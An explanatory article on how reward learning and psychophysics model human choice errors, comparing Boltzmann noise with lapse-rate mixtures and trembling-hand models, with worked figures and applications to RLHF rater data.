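# Lapses, slips and heavy-tailed errors in human choice data

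## What Boltzmann noise says about mistakes

Choice data record what people picked from a set of options, such as which of two chatbot answers a rater preferred, which lottery a subject took in an experiment, or which route a driver followed home. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use these records to estimate how much people value the options, a quantity economists call utility and machine-learning researchers call reward. People do not always pick what they value most, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how often, and how badly, they err.

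Many errors are small, as when someone wavers between two nearly equal options and takes the slightly worse one. Occasionally an error is large because a person hits the wrong button, stops paying attention or misreads an option, and the data then include a choice the person would take back at once. Researchers have three main ways to allow for large errors: they can add a fixed probability that a choice is random (a lapse rate), let the person "tremble" with a small probability, as game theorists do, or replace the usual noise with heavy-tailed noise, which keeps very large errors plausible. Most reward learners instead use Boltzmann choice, which makes a mistake exponentially less likely the more reward it loses.

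### From a choice to a reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the inference in a general form. A person picks one option from a set, roughly in line with a reward that the learner cannot see. In a comparison the set is explicit: the two items on the screen. In a demonstration it is implicit, and contains everything the person could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to switching off a robot. The person could have let the machine carry on and chose not to, so the machine should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. (A person who knocks the switch with an elbow leaves the same record.)

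The learner then works backwards. For each candidate reward it computes how probable the observed choice would be if that reward were the true one, and it multiplies its prior belief in the candidate by that probability. Many practical systems skip the full Bayesian calculation and search for the single reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. Both versions need a formula for the probability of a choice. Under Boltzmann choice it is

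P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. With only two options, A and B, this reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

which statisticians know as the logit or Bradley-Terry model. Beta (β) is the rationality parameter. At zero the person picks at random, and larger values mean fewer mistakes. In the limit of infinite beta the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward, so a single misclick would rule out the truth for good.

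The formula depends only on the product of beta and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learner therefore cannot estimate beta without a calibration reward that it already knows. The value gap between two options is beta times their difference in reward, which expresses that difference in units of the noise. When beta is 1, the value gap equals the difference in reward.

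The same formula gives the exact choice probabilities of a person who adds a random error to the reward of each option and picks the highest total, provided the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The choice of error distribution is thus an assumption about mistakes, even when nobody states it. Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, has the same structure but uses Gaussian errors.

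Boltzmann choice is the most widely used of these models, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to raters' comparisons and train a system to score well on it. The paper adds that the usual methods treat beta as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The model is appealing partly because its probabilities and their gradients have a closed form, which makes it convenient to use. It also satisfies Luce's axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on what other options are available.

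Jeon and colleagues give a more principled argument for the Boltzmann formula. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, many sets of choice probabilities are consistent with that fact. The set with the greatest entropy assumes the least beyond it. In that set, the logarithm of each option's probability is a linear function of its reward, with slope beta. This is the Boltzmann formula, and a larger average shortfall gives a smaller beta.

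The derivation is sound, but it assumes that we know only the average shortfall. A person who often picks a second-best option that is only slightly worse than the best can have the same average shortfall as one who chooses almost perfectly but occasionally picks something terrible. If we know that a person's errors are rare but large, the argument gives no support for using the Boltzmann formula.

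### The price of a large error

To fit a reward, a learner typically minimises the log loss. The log loss of a recorded choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, so an expected choice costs almost nothing and a surprising one costs a lot. Minimising the total is the same as finding the reward that makes the data most probable. For two options the loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)) when the person picked the better one and log(1 + exp(gap)) when the person picked the worse one. With beta at 1 the numbers are these:

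| Value gap | Chance of picking the worse option, Boltzmann | Same, Gaussian noise of equal spread | Log loss of a right answer, Boltzmann | Log loss of a wrong answer, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.29% | 0.0067 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0000018% | 0.000045 | 10.0 |
| 20 | about 2 in a billion | about 1 in 10²⁸ | 0.000000002 | 20.0 |

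Under Boltzmann noise, once the value gap exceeds a few units, each additional unit divides the error probability by about 2.7. A person should then make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of 10 and once in 485 million at a gap of 20, though no one can press the intended button that reliably.

Gaussian noise, which gives the probit model in economics, has an even thinner tail than Boltzmann noise. In the table, it has the same standard deviation as the Boltzmann noise, but it produces slightly more errors between close options and far fewer between distant ones. Its log loss for a wrong answer grows roughly with the square of the gap, to about 18 at a gap of 10 and 64 at a gap of 20, so switching to it makes large errors harder to account for.

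Most comparisons of chatbot answers probably belong near the top of the table. Kaufmann and colleagues report that screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on one instruction-following task. If the labellers shared one reward and every pair of answers had the same value gap, a gap of about 1.6 would produce that rate. Labellers also disagree because their tastes differ, so this estimate is rough, but it makes 2 a reasonable gap to assume for an ordinary comparison.

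When a person answers as the model assumes, each answer at a gap of 2 adds 0.37 units of log loss on average, counting both right and wrong answers. One wrong answer at a gap of 10 adds 10 units, as much as 27 of those answers. That is also as much as 79 right answers at a gap of 2, or roughly 1,500 right answers at a gap of 5.

A single choice can also reverse a learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner is 99.9% sure that option A is better than option B by 10, and the only alternative it considers is that B is better than A by 10. If it then observes one choice of B, the odds on the alternative rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the learner ends up 96% sure that B is better. This conclusion is correct if people err as the Boltzmann formula implies, but absurd if the person's hand slipped. A later choice of A over B would cancel the update, but a learner that sees the pair only once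 never observes one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an assumed human model close to the true one can still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

### Slips, lapses, misreadings and mistaken judgements

Whether people's large errors actually become exponentially rare is a psychological question, and the answer depends on what went wrong. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about cleaning a bathroom. One is sound, and the other recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. The value gap between them is 10, and the recorded choice is the dangerous one.

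A rater may know which answer is better and still hit the wrong button. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defines this kind of error, a slip, as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room. Another meant to switch off a camera's exposure meter and took a picture. Norman traced such slips to how people form intentions, activate learned routines and trigger those routines at the wrong moment. Raters could easily make what he calls a mode error, which is doing something that would have been right in a different situation, such as typing one program's commands into another. For example, a rater who has spent an hour marking the worse answer in each pair might keep doing so after moving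 to a task that asks for the better one.

Norman deliberately leaves out errors in setting goals and making decisions. James Reason, a British psychologist, called these "mistakes" in 1990. He defines slips and lapses as failures to carry out or remember a course of action, whether or not the plan was any good, and mistakes as failures of judgement in choosing the goal or the means. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces these definitions. The rater makes a mistake in this sense if she reads both answers properly and believes that the mixture is harmless.

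Reason's "lapse" is mainly a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets to give a dose on time. Researchers who model choices use the word for a choice made without regard to the options, for instance through inattention. A rater lapses in this sense if she clicks without having read either answer. She can also misread an answer, for example by taking "mix" for "never mix". The University of New Mexico's outline of Reason's taxonomy lists such perceptual confusions alongside inattention, among the errors of skilled routine. But misreadings differ from lapses in the modelling sense, because a rater who misreads still responds to something on the screen.

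Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, stresses that different types of error have different mechanisms. Boltzmann choice, by contrast, applies one rule to all of them.

A slip of the hand that misses by a centimetre when two answers are equally good will also miss by a centimetre when one of them is dangerous, because the distance between the buttons does not depend on what they stand for. Reason makes a similar argument in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. He says that how bad an error's result is depends largely on circumstances rather than on the error's psychological causes. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while a wrongly operated control was a necessary part of the chain of events at Chernobyl. His medical example is a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5. He complains that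 managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a "false symmetry" between causes and effects, so that a fatal outcome must come from a monumental blunder. Boltzmann choice includes a version of that symmetry, because it makes worse errors less likely.

The argument is even stronger for lapses. The value gap can affect a choice only if the person notices something about the options, so someone who notices nothing cannot be more careful when the gap is large.

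Two things could still make slips and lapses rarer when much is at stake. People who know in advance that a situation is dangerous may be more vigilant, and Reason thinks that professionals in risky fields have a duty to be. A rater whose instructions warn her that a batch concerns safety may well slow down. Her error rate would then fall as the announced stakes of the batch rose, but within the batch it would still not depend on the gap between any two answers. People also catch slips after making them. Norman points out that they need some sign that what they did differs from what they intended; one of his subjects poured orange juice into her coffee cup and noticed only when she wanted coffee. An interface that clears the screen after each click removes that sign. An interface that displays the chosen answer and offers an undo button might let raters correct their worst slips more often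 than their trivial ones.

Misreadings fall in between. James Reason describes train drivers who occasionally see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that point. Expectation and resemblance cause such errors, and both can be strong even when the options differ greatly in value. For example, "5 mg" looks much like "0.5 mg". A large difference in value makes misreading less likely only if it is visible in the text, and a whole paragraph of bad advice is harder to overlook than a missing "not".

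There is little evidence on how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators' reading as they compared answers. In that dataset, annotators who read less of an answer did not disagree more with others, although the paper allows that partial reading could make them overlook relevant information. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests that users may pay less attention when answers are long and detailed, and stay attentive when one answer is clearly right or wrong. If so, some lapses would become rarer as the gap between the answers grows. However, the paper proposes varying attention only for future modelling, and its own model keeps each user's attentiveness constant across prompts.

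Boltzmann choice fits mistaken judgements best, because people confuse two nearly equal answers more often than two very unequal ones, and a wider gap usually comes with more clues to the right answer. Mistakes caused by ignorance are an exception. Reason mentions a junior doctor who fails to reduce a dose because he does not know that kidney disease requires it. Such a doctor errs every time, however much depends on it, and a learner cannot fully account for errors like this by adjusting beta. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting beta to simulated people with systematic biases was useful but could not always represent their behaviour accurately.

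There is good reason to expect an error floor, an error rate that remains however large the value gap is. Psychology makes a floor plausible, and economists can look for one directly by offering choices between two lotteries, one plainly worse than the other.

### The rater who sometimes does not look

Now suppose that the rater clicks without looking 2% of the time, and otherwise reads both answers and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1. When she does not look, she is equally likely to hit either button, so half of those clicks are wrong. Her error rate on pairs like the bleach question is therefore just over 1%, compared with 0.0045% under Boltzmann choice alone.

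Over 10,000 such pairs, she picks the dangerous answer about 100 times. Fewer than one of those errors comes from the 98% of pairs she read. If a learner assumes plain Boltzmann choice and starts from the correct reward, its predicted total log loss on these pairs is about 5 units, but its actual loss is about 1,000. Almost all of the actual loss comes from the 1% of clicks that carry no information about what she wants.

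No single value of beta describes a person who usually reads carefully but sometimes doesn't read at all. To make a 1% error rate unsurprising at a reward difference of 10, the learner has to cut beta from 1 to about 0.46. But that beta implies that she picks the worse answer 29% of the time at a reward difference of 2, when her real rate there is about 13%.

Some reward-learning methods have allowed for lapses from early on. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper many later authors treat as a founding text of RLHF, assumed that a labeller follows the Boltzmann formula in 90% of cases and answers at random in the rest.

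## The lapse-rate mixture

The assumption that Christiano and colleagues made is one case of a general formula. On each question the person lapses with probability ε (epsilon, the lapse rate) and picks at random. Otherwise she follows the ordinary choice rule. For two options A and B, the probability that she picks A is

P(A) = (1 − ε) · σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))) + ε/2

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid curve of the two-option Boltzmann model. Statisticians call such a formula a mixture, because it averages the predictions of two different processes, and economists use the same formula under the name of tremble. When ε is zero it reduces to Boltzmann choice. When ε is larger, P(A) climbs towards 1 − ε/2 as A gets better and never passes it. The missing ε/2 is the error floor, or 1% for the rater who does not look 2% of the time.

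With K options, the random picks spread over all of them:

P(c) = (1 − ε) · exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)) + ε/K

People who lapse may not pick evenly, though; a bored rater may nearly always click the left-hand button. The model can allow for this by replacing 1/K with g(c), the probability that a lapsing person picks option c. If ε is 2% and a lapsing rater clicks left nine times in ten, her error floor is 1.8% when the better answer is on the right and 0.2% when it is on the left. If the interface shuffles the sides, the floors average 1%, and the simpler formula still gives the right overall error rate. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses the biased version for an experiment in which subjects judged how fast flashes or beeps came, with one floor for slow rates and another for fast ones. The two floors add up to ε, and their ratio gives the bias.

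### The psychometric function

The most careful work on this model comes from vision science. In a typical experiment an observer sees two brief displays, one of which contains a faint pattern, and must say which one it was. The experimenter repeats the task at several contrasts and plots the share of right answers against the contrast. The resulting curve is the psychometric function. At very low contrast the observer guesses and gets half the answers right. As the contrast rises the curve climbs, but it may stop a little short of 100%, because people blink and press wrong buttons. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write the curve as

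ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ (gamma) is 0.5 when there are two alternatives, and λ (lambda) is how far the proportion of right answers stays below 1 even for strong stimuli. Vision scientists mostly want the threshold and slope of F. The threshold is the strength at which F reaches one half, which corresponds to about 75% right answers, and the slope is how steeply F rises at that point. They care about γ and λ only because a wrong value for either distorts the estimates of the threshold and slope.

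Comparisons of chatbot answers can be described the same way, with the difference in reward replacing stimulus strength and the slope playing the role of beta. The steeper the curve, the smaller the difference at which a person stops guessing and starts choosing reliably. Some vision tasks match the mixture even more closely. In *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism*, participants judged whether a circle lay to the left or the right, so x could be negative or positive, and the analysis used the curve λ + (1 − 2λ) · F(x). With ε = 2λ and a sigmoid for F, this is the two-option mixture.

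### Two meanings of "lapse rate"

Authors use "lapse rate" for both quantities, which makes the factor of two in that conversion easy to miss. In *Approximate Bayesian Inference for Psychometric Functions using MCMC Sampling*, Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) use it for ε, the share of trials on which the observer answers at random, for example because she blinked. Wichmann and Hill's λ is the share of trials on which a lapse leads to an error. With n alternatives, a random answer is right one time in n, so λ = ε · (1 − 1/n). λ is therefore half of ε with two alternatives, two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten. The two quantities differ most with two alternatives, the format of RLHF comparisons.

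Both meanings are in current use. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate that lowers the ceiling of the curve to 97.5%. *Psychophysics with children* counts one error in 16 very easy trials (6.25%) as a lapse rate of 12.5%. Wichmann and Hill instead cap λ at 0.06 and remark that an observer who really exceeds this needs encouragement or possibly replacement. In a two-option task, their cap allows the observer to guess at random on 12% of trials. Anyone who borrows a published lapse rate for a reward model should check which quantity it is, because mistaking a 5% λ for a 5% ε halves the error floor.

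Wichmann and Hill also point out that a lapse does not always lead to a guess. If the observer misses the response deadline and the experimenter scores the trial as wrong, the error floor is ε, regardless of the number of alternatives.

### What a wrong answer costs under the mixture

The mixture gives a wrong answer a probability of at least ε/2, so the log loss on that answer is at most −ln(ε/2). When ε is 2%, this maximum is 4.6, so the misclick on the bleach question has a log loss of 4.6 instead of 10. With the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the maximum is 3.0.

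The effect on the fitted reward depends on the gradient of the loss, since that is what moves the fit. The pull of an observation is the size of the gradient that it exerts on the fitted value gap. Let p be the probability of the wrong answer under the Boltzmann formula alone. Without lapses, the pull of a wrong answer is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the gap widens and stays there. Differentiating the log loss of the mixture gives

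pull = w · (1 − p), where w = (1 − ε) · p / ((1 − ε) · p + ε/2)

The numerator of the extra factor w is the probability that the person paid attention and still chose wrongly, and the denominator is the total probability of a wrong choice. By Bayes' rule, w is therefore the probability that a given wrong answer was not a lapse. The learner reduces the pull of each wrong answer according to the probability that it was a lapse, so nobody has to flag suspicious answers. At a gap of 10, with ε at 2%, the numerator is about 0.000044 and the denominator about 0.01, so the pull falls from about 1 to about 0.004.

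| Value gap | Log loss of a wrong answer, Boltzmann | Same, mixture with ε = 2% | Probability that it was not a lapse | Pull, Boltzmann | Pull, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 98% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 0.00002% | 1.00 | 0.0000002 |

When two options are close in value, the mixture hardly differs from Boltzmann choice. The pull of a wrong answer peaks at 0.82 when the gap is 2.3, then weakens. At a gap of about 4.6, a wrong answer is as likely to be a lapse as a considered error. Beyond that, the pull soon shrinks by a factor of nearly 2.7 for each further unit.

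The mixture also prevents the reversal of belief described earlier, in which a single choice of B overturned a near-certainty that A was better by 10. With a 2% lapse rate, the same choice multiplies the odds by about 99 instead of 22,000, and the learner is only 9% sure that B is better, instead of 96%. A second choice of B would raise this to 91%. That seems about right if lapses are independent, since two in a row on the same pair would be rare. But the update is too quick if the rater has stopped reading for the whole afternoon, and lapses that vary over time need a richer model.

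The mixture gives weaker protection when there are many options, because the maximum loss from one choice is −ln(ε/K), where ε is the lapse rate and K is the number of options. At a 2% lapse rate, the maximum is 5.3 for four options and 17.7 for a driver with a million possible routes, so a single odd route can still strongly affect the fit. Random picking is also least plausible when there are many options. A driver who misses a turn ends up on a route close to the intended one, so a lapse distribution g(c) that favours such neighbours would describe the error better and reduce its loss.

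### A likelihood with more than one peak

The mixture's robustness can make it harder to fit. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-likelihood is concave in the reward differences, so it has no false peaks, and a search that always moves uphill ends at the best fit. Concavity requires that the pull of a wrong answer on the fit never weaken as the reward gap widens. Under the mixture it does weaken, so the likelihood can have several peaks.

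Suppose an answer's reward is one unknown weight times its score for accuracy, with beta set to 1. A rater compares 20 pairs whose scores differ by one point and prefers the more accurate answer in 17 of them. The best Boltzmann fit gives a weight of 1.73. She then compares a pair whose scores differ by ten points and misclicks, choosing the less accurate answer. The fitted weight falls to 0.07, which would mean she hardly cares about accuracy.

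Under the mixture with ε at 2%, the likelihood has a peak at a weight of 1.79, where the misclick counts as a lapse. It has a second peak at 0.07, where the misclick counts as a real choice and the rater's other 20 answers are little better than coin flips. The data are about four times as probable at the first peak, but a search that only climbs will stop at the second if it starts from a weight of zero or from the Boltzmann fit. Starting the search from several weights, some of them large, finds the higher peak in this example. It is harder to be sure of finding the highest peak in a model with thousands of weights.

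### When the fit ignores lapses

Wichmann and Hill show how much a single lapse can distort a fitted psychometric function. In their example, an observer works through six blocks of 50 trials at increasing contrast and answers every trial in the easiest block correctly until the last, when the observer blinks and guesses wrong. With λ fixed at zero, this one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve can accommodate an error at high contrast only by becoming shallower everywhere. With λ free to vary, the slope barely changes, to 1.062, and the estimate of λ is 0.014.

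They concede that the example may look exaggerated, because the easiest block sits far from the others. To see how much lapses distort the fits in more ordinary experiments, they simulated an observer whose true curve they knew. The observer answered questions at six stimulus strengths, arranged in seven ways, some mostly hard and some mostly easy. The number of trials at each strength ranged from 20 to 160, and the true λ from 0 to 5%. They fitted every data set twice, once with λ fixed at zero and once with λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06. With 2,000 data sets for each combination of settings, this made 672,000 simulations.

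Fixing λ at zero biased the estimates whenever the true lapse rate was above zero, and the bias grew with that rate. The fitted slope was up to 30% too low. In a reward model, where the slope corresponds to beta, this bias would make a person's choices seem noisier than they are. The error in the threshold was smaller, at most about 8% of the range of stimulus strengths. The bias was largest for arrangements with stimuli easy enough for F to exceed 0.9, because an error lowers the likelihood most where the model expects near-perfect performance.

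The bias from ignoring lapses stayed the same size as the number of trials grew, but the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value, so more data would make an analyst more confident in it. At 960 trials, the bias was significant for every arrangement of stimuli and nearly every lapse rate above zero, and the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. Wichmann and Hill count a bias as significant when it exceeds a quarter of the estimate's standard deviation, so its significance at 960 trials partly reflects the greater precision of the estimates.

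Wichmann and Hill give two reasons against asking only hard questions to avoid the bias from lapses. An experimenter does not know in advance which questions an observer will find hard, and easy questions make the estimate of the slope more precise. Avoiding easy questions also does not fully remove the bias, since lapses significantly biased the estimated threshold even when no stimulus gave more than 80% correct answers.

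They recommended leaving λ free within a narrow range. In their simulations, this made the estimates of threshold and slope essentially unbiased with about 480 trials or more, whatever the arrangement of stimuli. With only 120 trials, the fitted slopes were slightly too steep. Later experimenters followed the advice and adjusted the range. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, for example, allows λ up to 0.1, since elderly people and patients may be less attentive.

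### Prins and the failed cure

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the exercise with a large number of his own simulated experiments. He found the same bias when the fit assumes no lapses, but significant and systematic bias remained in both threshold and slope when he freed the lapse rate as Wichmann and Hill suggest.

Linares and López-Moliner got the same result as Prins in the documentation of quickpsy, their package for fitting psychometric functions. They simulated the seven arrangements of stimuli with 160 trials at each strength. Thresholds came out too high when the fit ignored lapses, and letting λ vary did not always correct them. This test is much smaller, with ten simulated data sets per setting where Wichmann and Hill had 2,000, and it checks only the threshold. Still, the two replications together are good reason to doubt that a free lapse rate is a general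 remedy.

Prins traces the problem to the placement of the stimuli. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, on his laboratory's website, he reports that the bias was worst when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. Such a method chooses each stimulus based on the answers so far, usually to estimate the threshold as quickly as possible, so it may present few stimuli easy enough to reveal a lapse. If the analyst then estimates the lapse rate as a free parameter, its uncertainty carries over into the threshold and slope estimates, and the bias can even get worse.

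The spillover can arise when an observer gets slightly fewer right answers than expected at the highest contrast in the experiment. A curve with a low ceiling and a steep rise can produce this result, and so can a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a slower rise. Without data from still higher contrasts, the two curves fit almost equally well, so chance fluctuations determine which one is chosen. Because λ cannot go below zero, the effects of these fluctuations do not fully cancel out.

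### Learning the lapse rate from easy questions

Prins develops the Palamedes Toolbox with Frederick Kingdom, and its example *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* illustrates the difficulty. It simulates an observer who never lapses and answers 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five strengths. Even at the highest strength, the observer is right only 85% of the time. The best joint fit puts λ at 0.066 although the true value is 0, and compensates with a slope of 1.27 instead of 1 and a threshold of −0.29 instead of 0. Curves with λ at 0, 0.066 and 0.1 are virtually identical over the range of strengths tested and differ noticeably only beyond it. The 3,000 trials reduced the initial uncertainty about λ only slightly.

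An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a value gap of about 1.75, close to the gap that agreement between labellers suggests for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. Even a very large preference data set made up of pairs with gaps of this size can contain little information about how often its raters lapse.

Lapses are easiest to detect on easy questions, where the ordinary choice rule predicts almost no errors. On hard questions, errors from lapses are mixed with errors from indecision. Suppose a rater has a beta of 1 and never lapses, and we want to rule out a 5% lapse rate. If all the pairs differ in reward by 1 or 2, a model with 5% lapses and a beta of 1.09 predicts 73.6% and 87.9% right answers, while the true model predicts 73.1% and 88.1%. It would take roughly 70,000 answers, split evenly between the two kinds of pair, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the true model.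 If the pairs differ by 10, the model with lapses predicts 2.5% errors and the true model practically none, so about 120 answers are enough.

Prins's simplest remedy is to include what the Palamedes Toolbox calls "free trials", with a stimulus so strong that a wrong answer is almost certainly a lapse. In an RLHF data set, the counterpart would be a pair in which one answer is plainly absurd. These trials constrain the lapse rate, which makes the estimates of the other parameters more precise.

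Very easy trials help estimate the lapse rate, a nuisance parameter, but they leave fewer trials for measuring the threshold. Prins's "psi-marginal" method (2013) decides during the experiment when to use them. It tracks uncertainty about the lapse rate but chooses each stimulus only to reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope. It therefore presents a very easy stimulus only when a better estimate of the lapse rate is the best way to improve the estimates of those two parameters.

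Another remedy is to fit a single lapse rate to all of a person's data, so that the estimate rests on many more trials. This is reasonable because a person who is not looking cannot tell one experimental condition from another. A hierarchical model goes further and uses data from all observers to estimate each one's lapse rate. The Palamedes Toolbox also recommends stating beforehand which lapse rates are plausible, and notes that these differ between experienced observers, young children and undergraduates who take part for course credit.

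A few easy questions cannot measure a person's lapse rate precisely. In *Psychophysics with children* each participant answered 16 catch trials, and most made no errors. A participant who lapses on 10% of trials, and so errs on 5%, has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right. Sixteen trials are enough to expose someone who is barely paying attention, but not to distinguish a good observer from a fairly careless one. Wichmann and Hill say that λ as they fit it is a poor estimate of a person's true lapse rate. That is acceptable for estimating the threshold and slope, which is all they want, but not for a developer who wants to know which raters are careless.

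Errors on easy questions may also have causes other than lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the stimulus, because a subject with poor sensitivity would also make errors on the easiest stimuli. Even a persistent floor of errors need not mean inattention. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* fitted the same kind of curve to a three-alternative listening task in which some children could not do better than chance even with the largest difference in pitch. The fitted λ reached 50 to 60% in some cases, which the paper interprets as a sign of the task's difficulty. Ignorance like that of Reason's junior doctor would raise the floor in the same way.

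### Fixing the rate instead

An analyst with too few easy questions to estimate ε can fix it at a small value. *Fitting psychometric functions*, a supplement on the website of the vision scientist Jenny Read, does this for a depth perception study in which subjects judged whether a target was nearer or farther away. The difficulty depended on the disparity between the two eyes' images. One subject, M2, seems to have had a threshold of about 0.2 arcminutes. At 5 arcminutes, 25 times the threshold, M2 still gave one wrong answer in ten, apparently by pressing the wrong button.

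Read's model uses Gaussian noise, so without lapses the probability of such an error is too small for the software to represent, and its logarithm comes out as minus infinity. The fit can avoid this only by making the threshold vastly too large, which fits all the other data poorly. With the lapse rate fixed at 1%, so that 1% of answers are random, the log-probability of the error is −5.3, and the trials near the threshold determine the fit again. The supplement reports that any rate from 0.05% to 5% tends to give very similar thresholds. Across that hundredfold range, the log loss of M2's error falls only from 8.3 to 3.7.

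Wichmann and Hill were more cautious about fixing the lapse rate λ. In a further two million simulations, they fixed it at various values above zero and found that threshold and slope estimates were unbiased only if the true λ was within 0.01 of the fixed value. They considered this margin too narrow because, in their experience, λ fitted to a single observer's data ranged from 0 to 0.05.

The two findings are compatible because the errors fall at different value gaps. At a gap of 10, a wrong answer has a pull of 0.02 if ε is 0.5% and 0.002 if ε is 5%, both negligible. At a gap of 4, the same rates give pulls of 0.86 and 0.40. M2's slip is at a large gap, where almost any rate will do. Wichmann and Hill's easier stimuli give between 95% and 99.5% right answers, equivalent to gaps between 3 and 5, where a wrong answer is ambiguous and the assumed rate strongly affects how much weight it gets.

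## Trembles in game theory and in lottery experiments

Economists usually call the random part of this mixture a tremble, a term best known from game theory. Game theorists assume that trembles are too rare to observe and use them to check whether a strategy makes sense. In laboratory choices between lotteries, trembles are frequent enough for experimenters to count.

### The trembling hand

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only her own. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, describes it as a self-enforcing norm, because nobody who expects the others to follow it has a reason to break it.

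Some equilibria are nevertheless absurd. Suppose two players each choose between a first and a second action without seeing what the other does. Each receives 1 if both take the first action, and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to take the first action, but also for both to take the second, because a player who switches alone still receives 0 and so has no reason to switch.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed to discard such equilibria by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose the other player intends the second action but takes the first with a small probability δ. The second action still yields 0 for certain, while the first now yields δ on average. The first action is better however small δ is, so the equilibrium in which both players take the second is discarded. The equilibrium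 in which both take the first remains, because if the other player slips to the second with probability δ, the first action still yields 1 − δ on average, compared with 0 for the second.

The general test, trembling-hand perfection, works in the same way. The theorist requires each player to take every available action with at least some tiny probability, finds the equilibria of this altered game, and then shrinks these probabilities to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of the altered games for at least one way of shrinking the probabilities.

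The test can rule out the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. The lecture slides *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) give an example with three actions. If either player takes the first action, both get nothing. If both take the middle one, each gets 1, and if both take the last, each gets 2. If one takes the middle action and the other takes the last, the player who took the middle action gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both taking the last action is an equilibrium, but the middle action never gives a player less than the last, and it gives more if the other player takes the middle one. Any chance of that makes the middle action better, so only the equilibrium in which each player gets 1 is perfect.

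Selten was mainly concerned with games in which players move in turn. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens a ruinous price war against any rival who opens across the street. If the rival believes the threat and stays away, the shopkeeper loses nothing by making it, because he never has to carry it out. The two plans form an equilibrium, though the shopkeeper would probably be unwilling to ruin himself if the rival did open. In 1965 Selten had already required an equilibrium to remain one in every subgame, meaning every later part of the game that is a game in itself. That rule excludes the empty threat. But van Damme shows, for a game of this form, that if the rival can enter in two ways that the shopkeeper cannot tell apart, the rule no longer excludes the threat, because the shopkeeper's decision does not begin a subgame.

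With trembles, the rival sometimes enters by accident. The shopkeeper then actually has to decide whether to start the price war, so planning to start it is a bad plan. Selten also proves that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

### What a bad move tells the other player

The trembling-hand assumption also determines what players should conclude from a mistake. A perfectly rational player never makes a bad move, so if a theory assumes perfect rationality, it is not obvious what players should do after one. Van Damme writes that a theorist can either drop the assumption of perfect rationality or suppose that the written game leaves something out, such as a private benefit the rival gets from opening a shop. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Under the trembling-hand assumption, a bad move is an accident,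 and the player who made it will act sensibly from then on.

A lapse model treats a misclick much as game theorists treat a tremble, except that it also weighs the possibility that the person meant the choice. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* finds it logically consistent to attribute every irrational move to a tremble by an otherwise rational player, but questions whether this is empirically plausible. If an opponent has made three bad moves in a row, the cause is probably a habit rather than a series of accidents.

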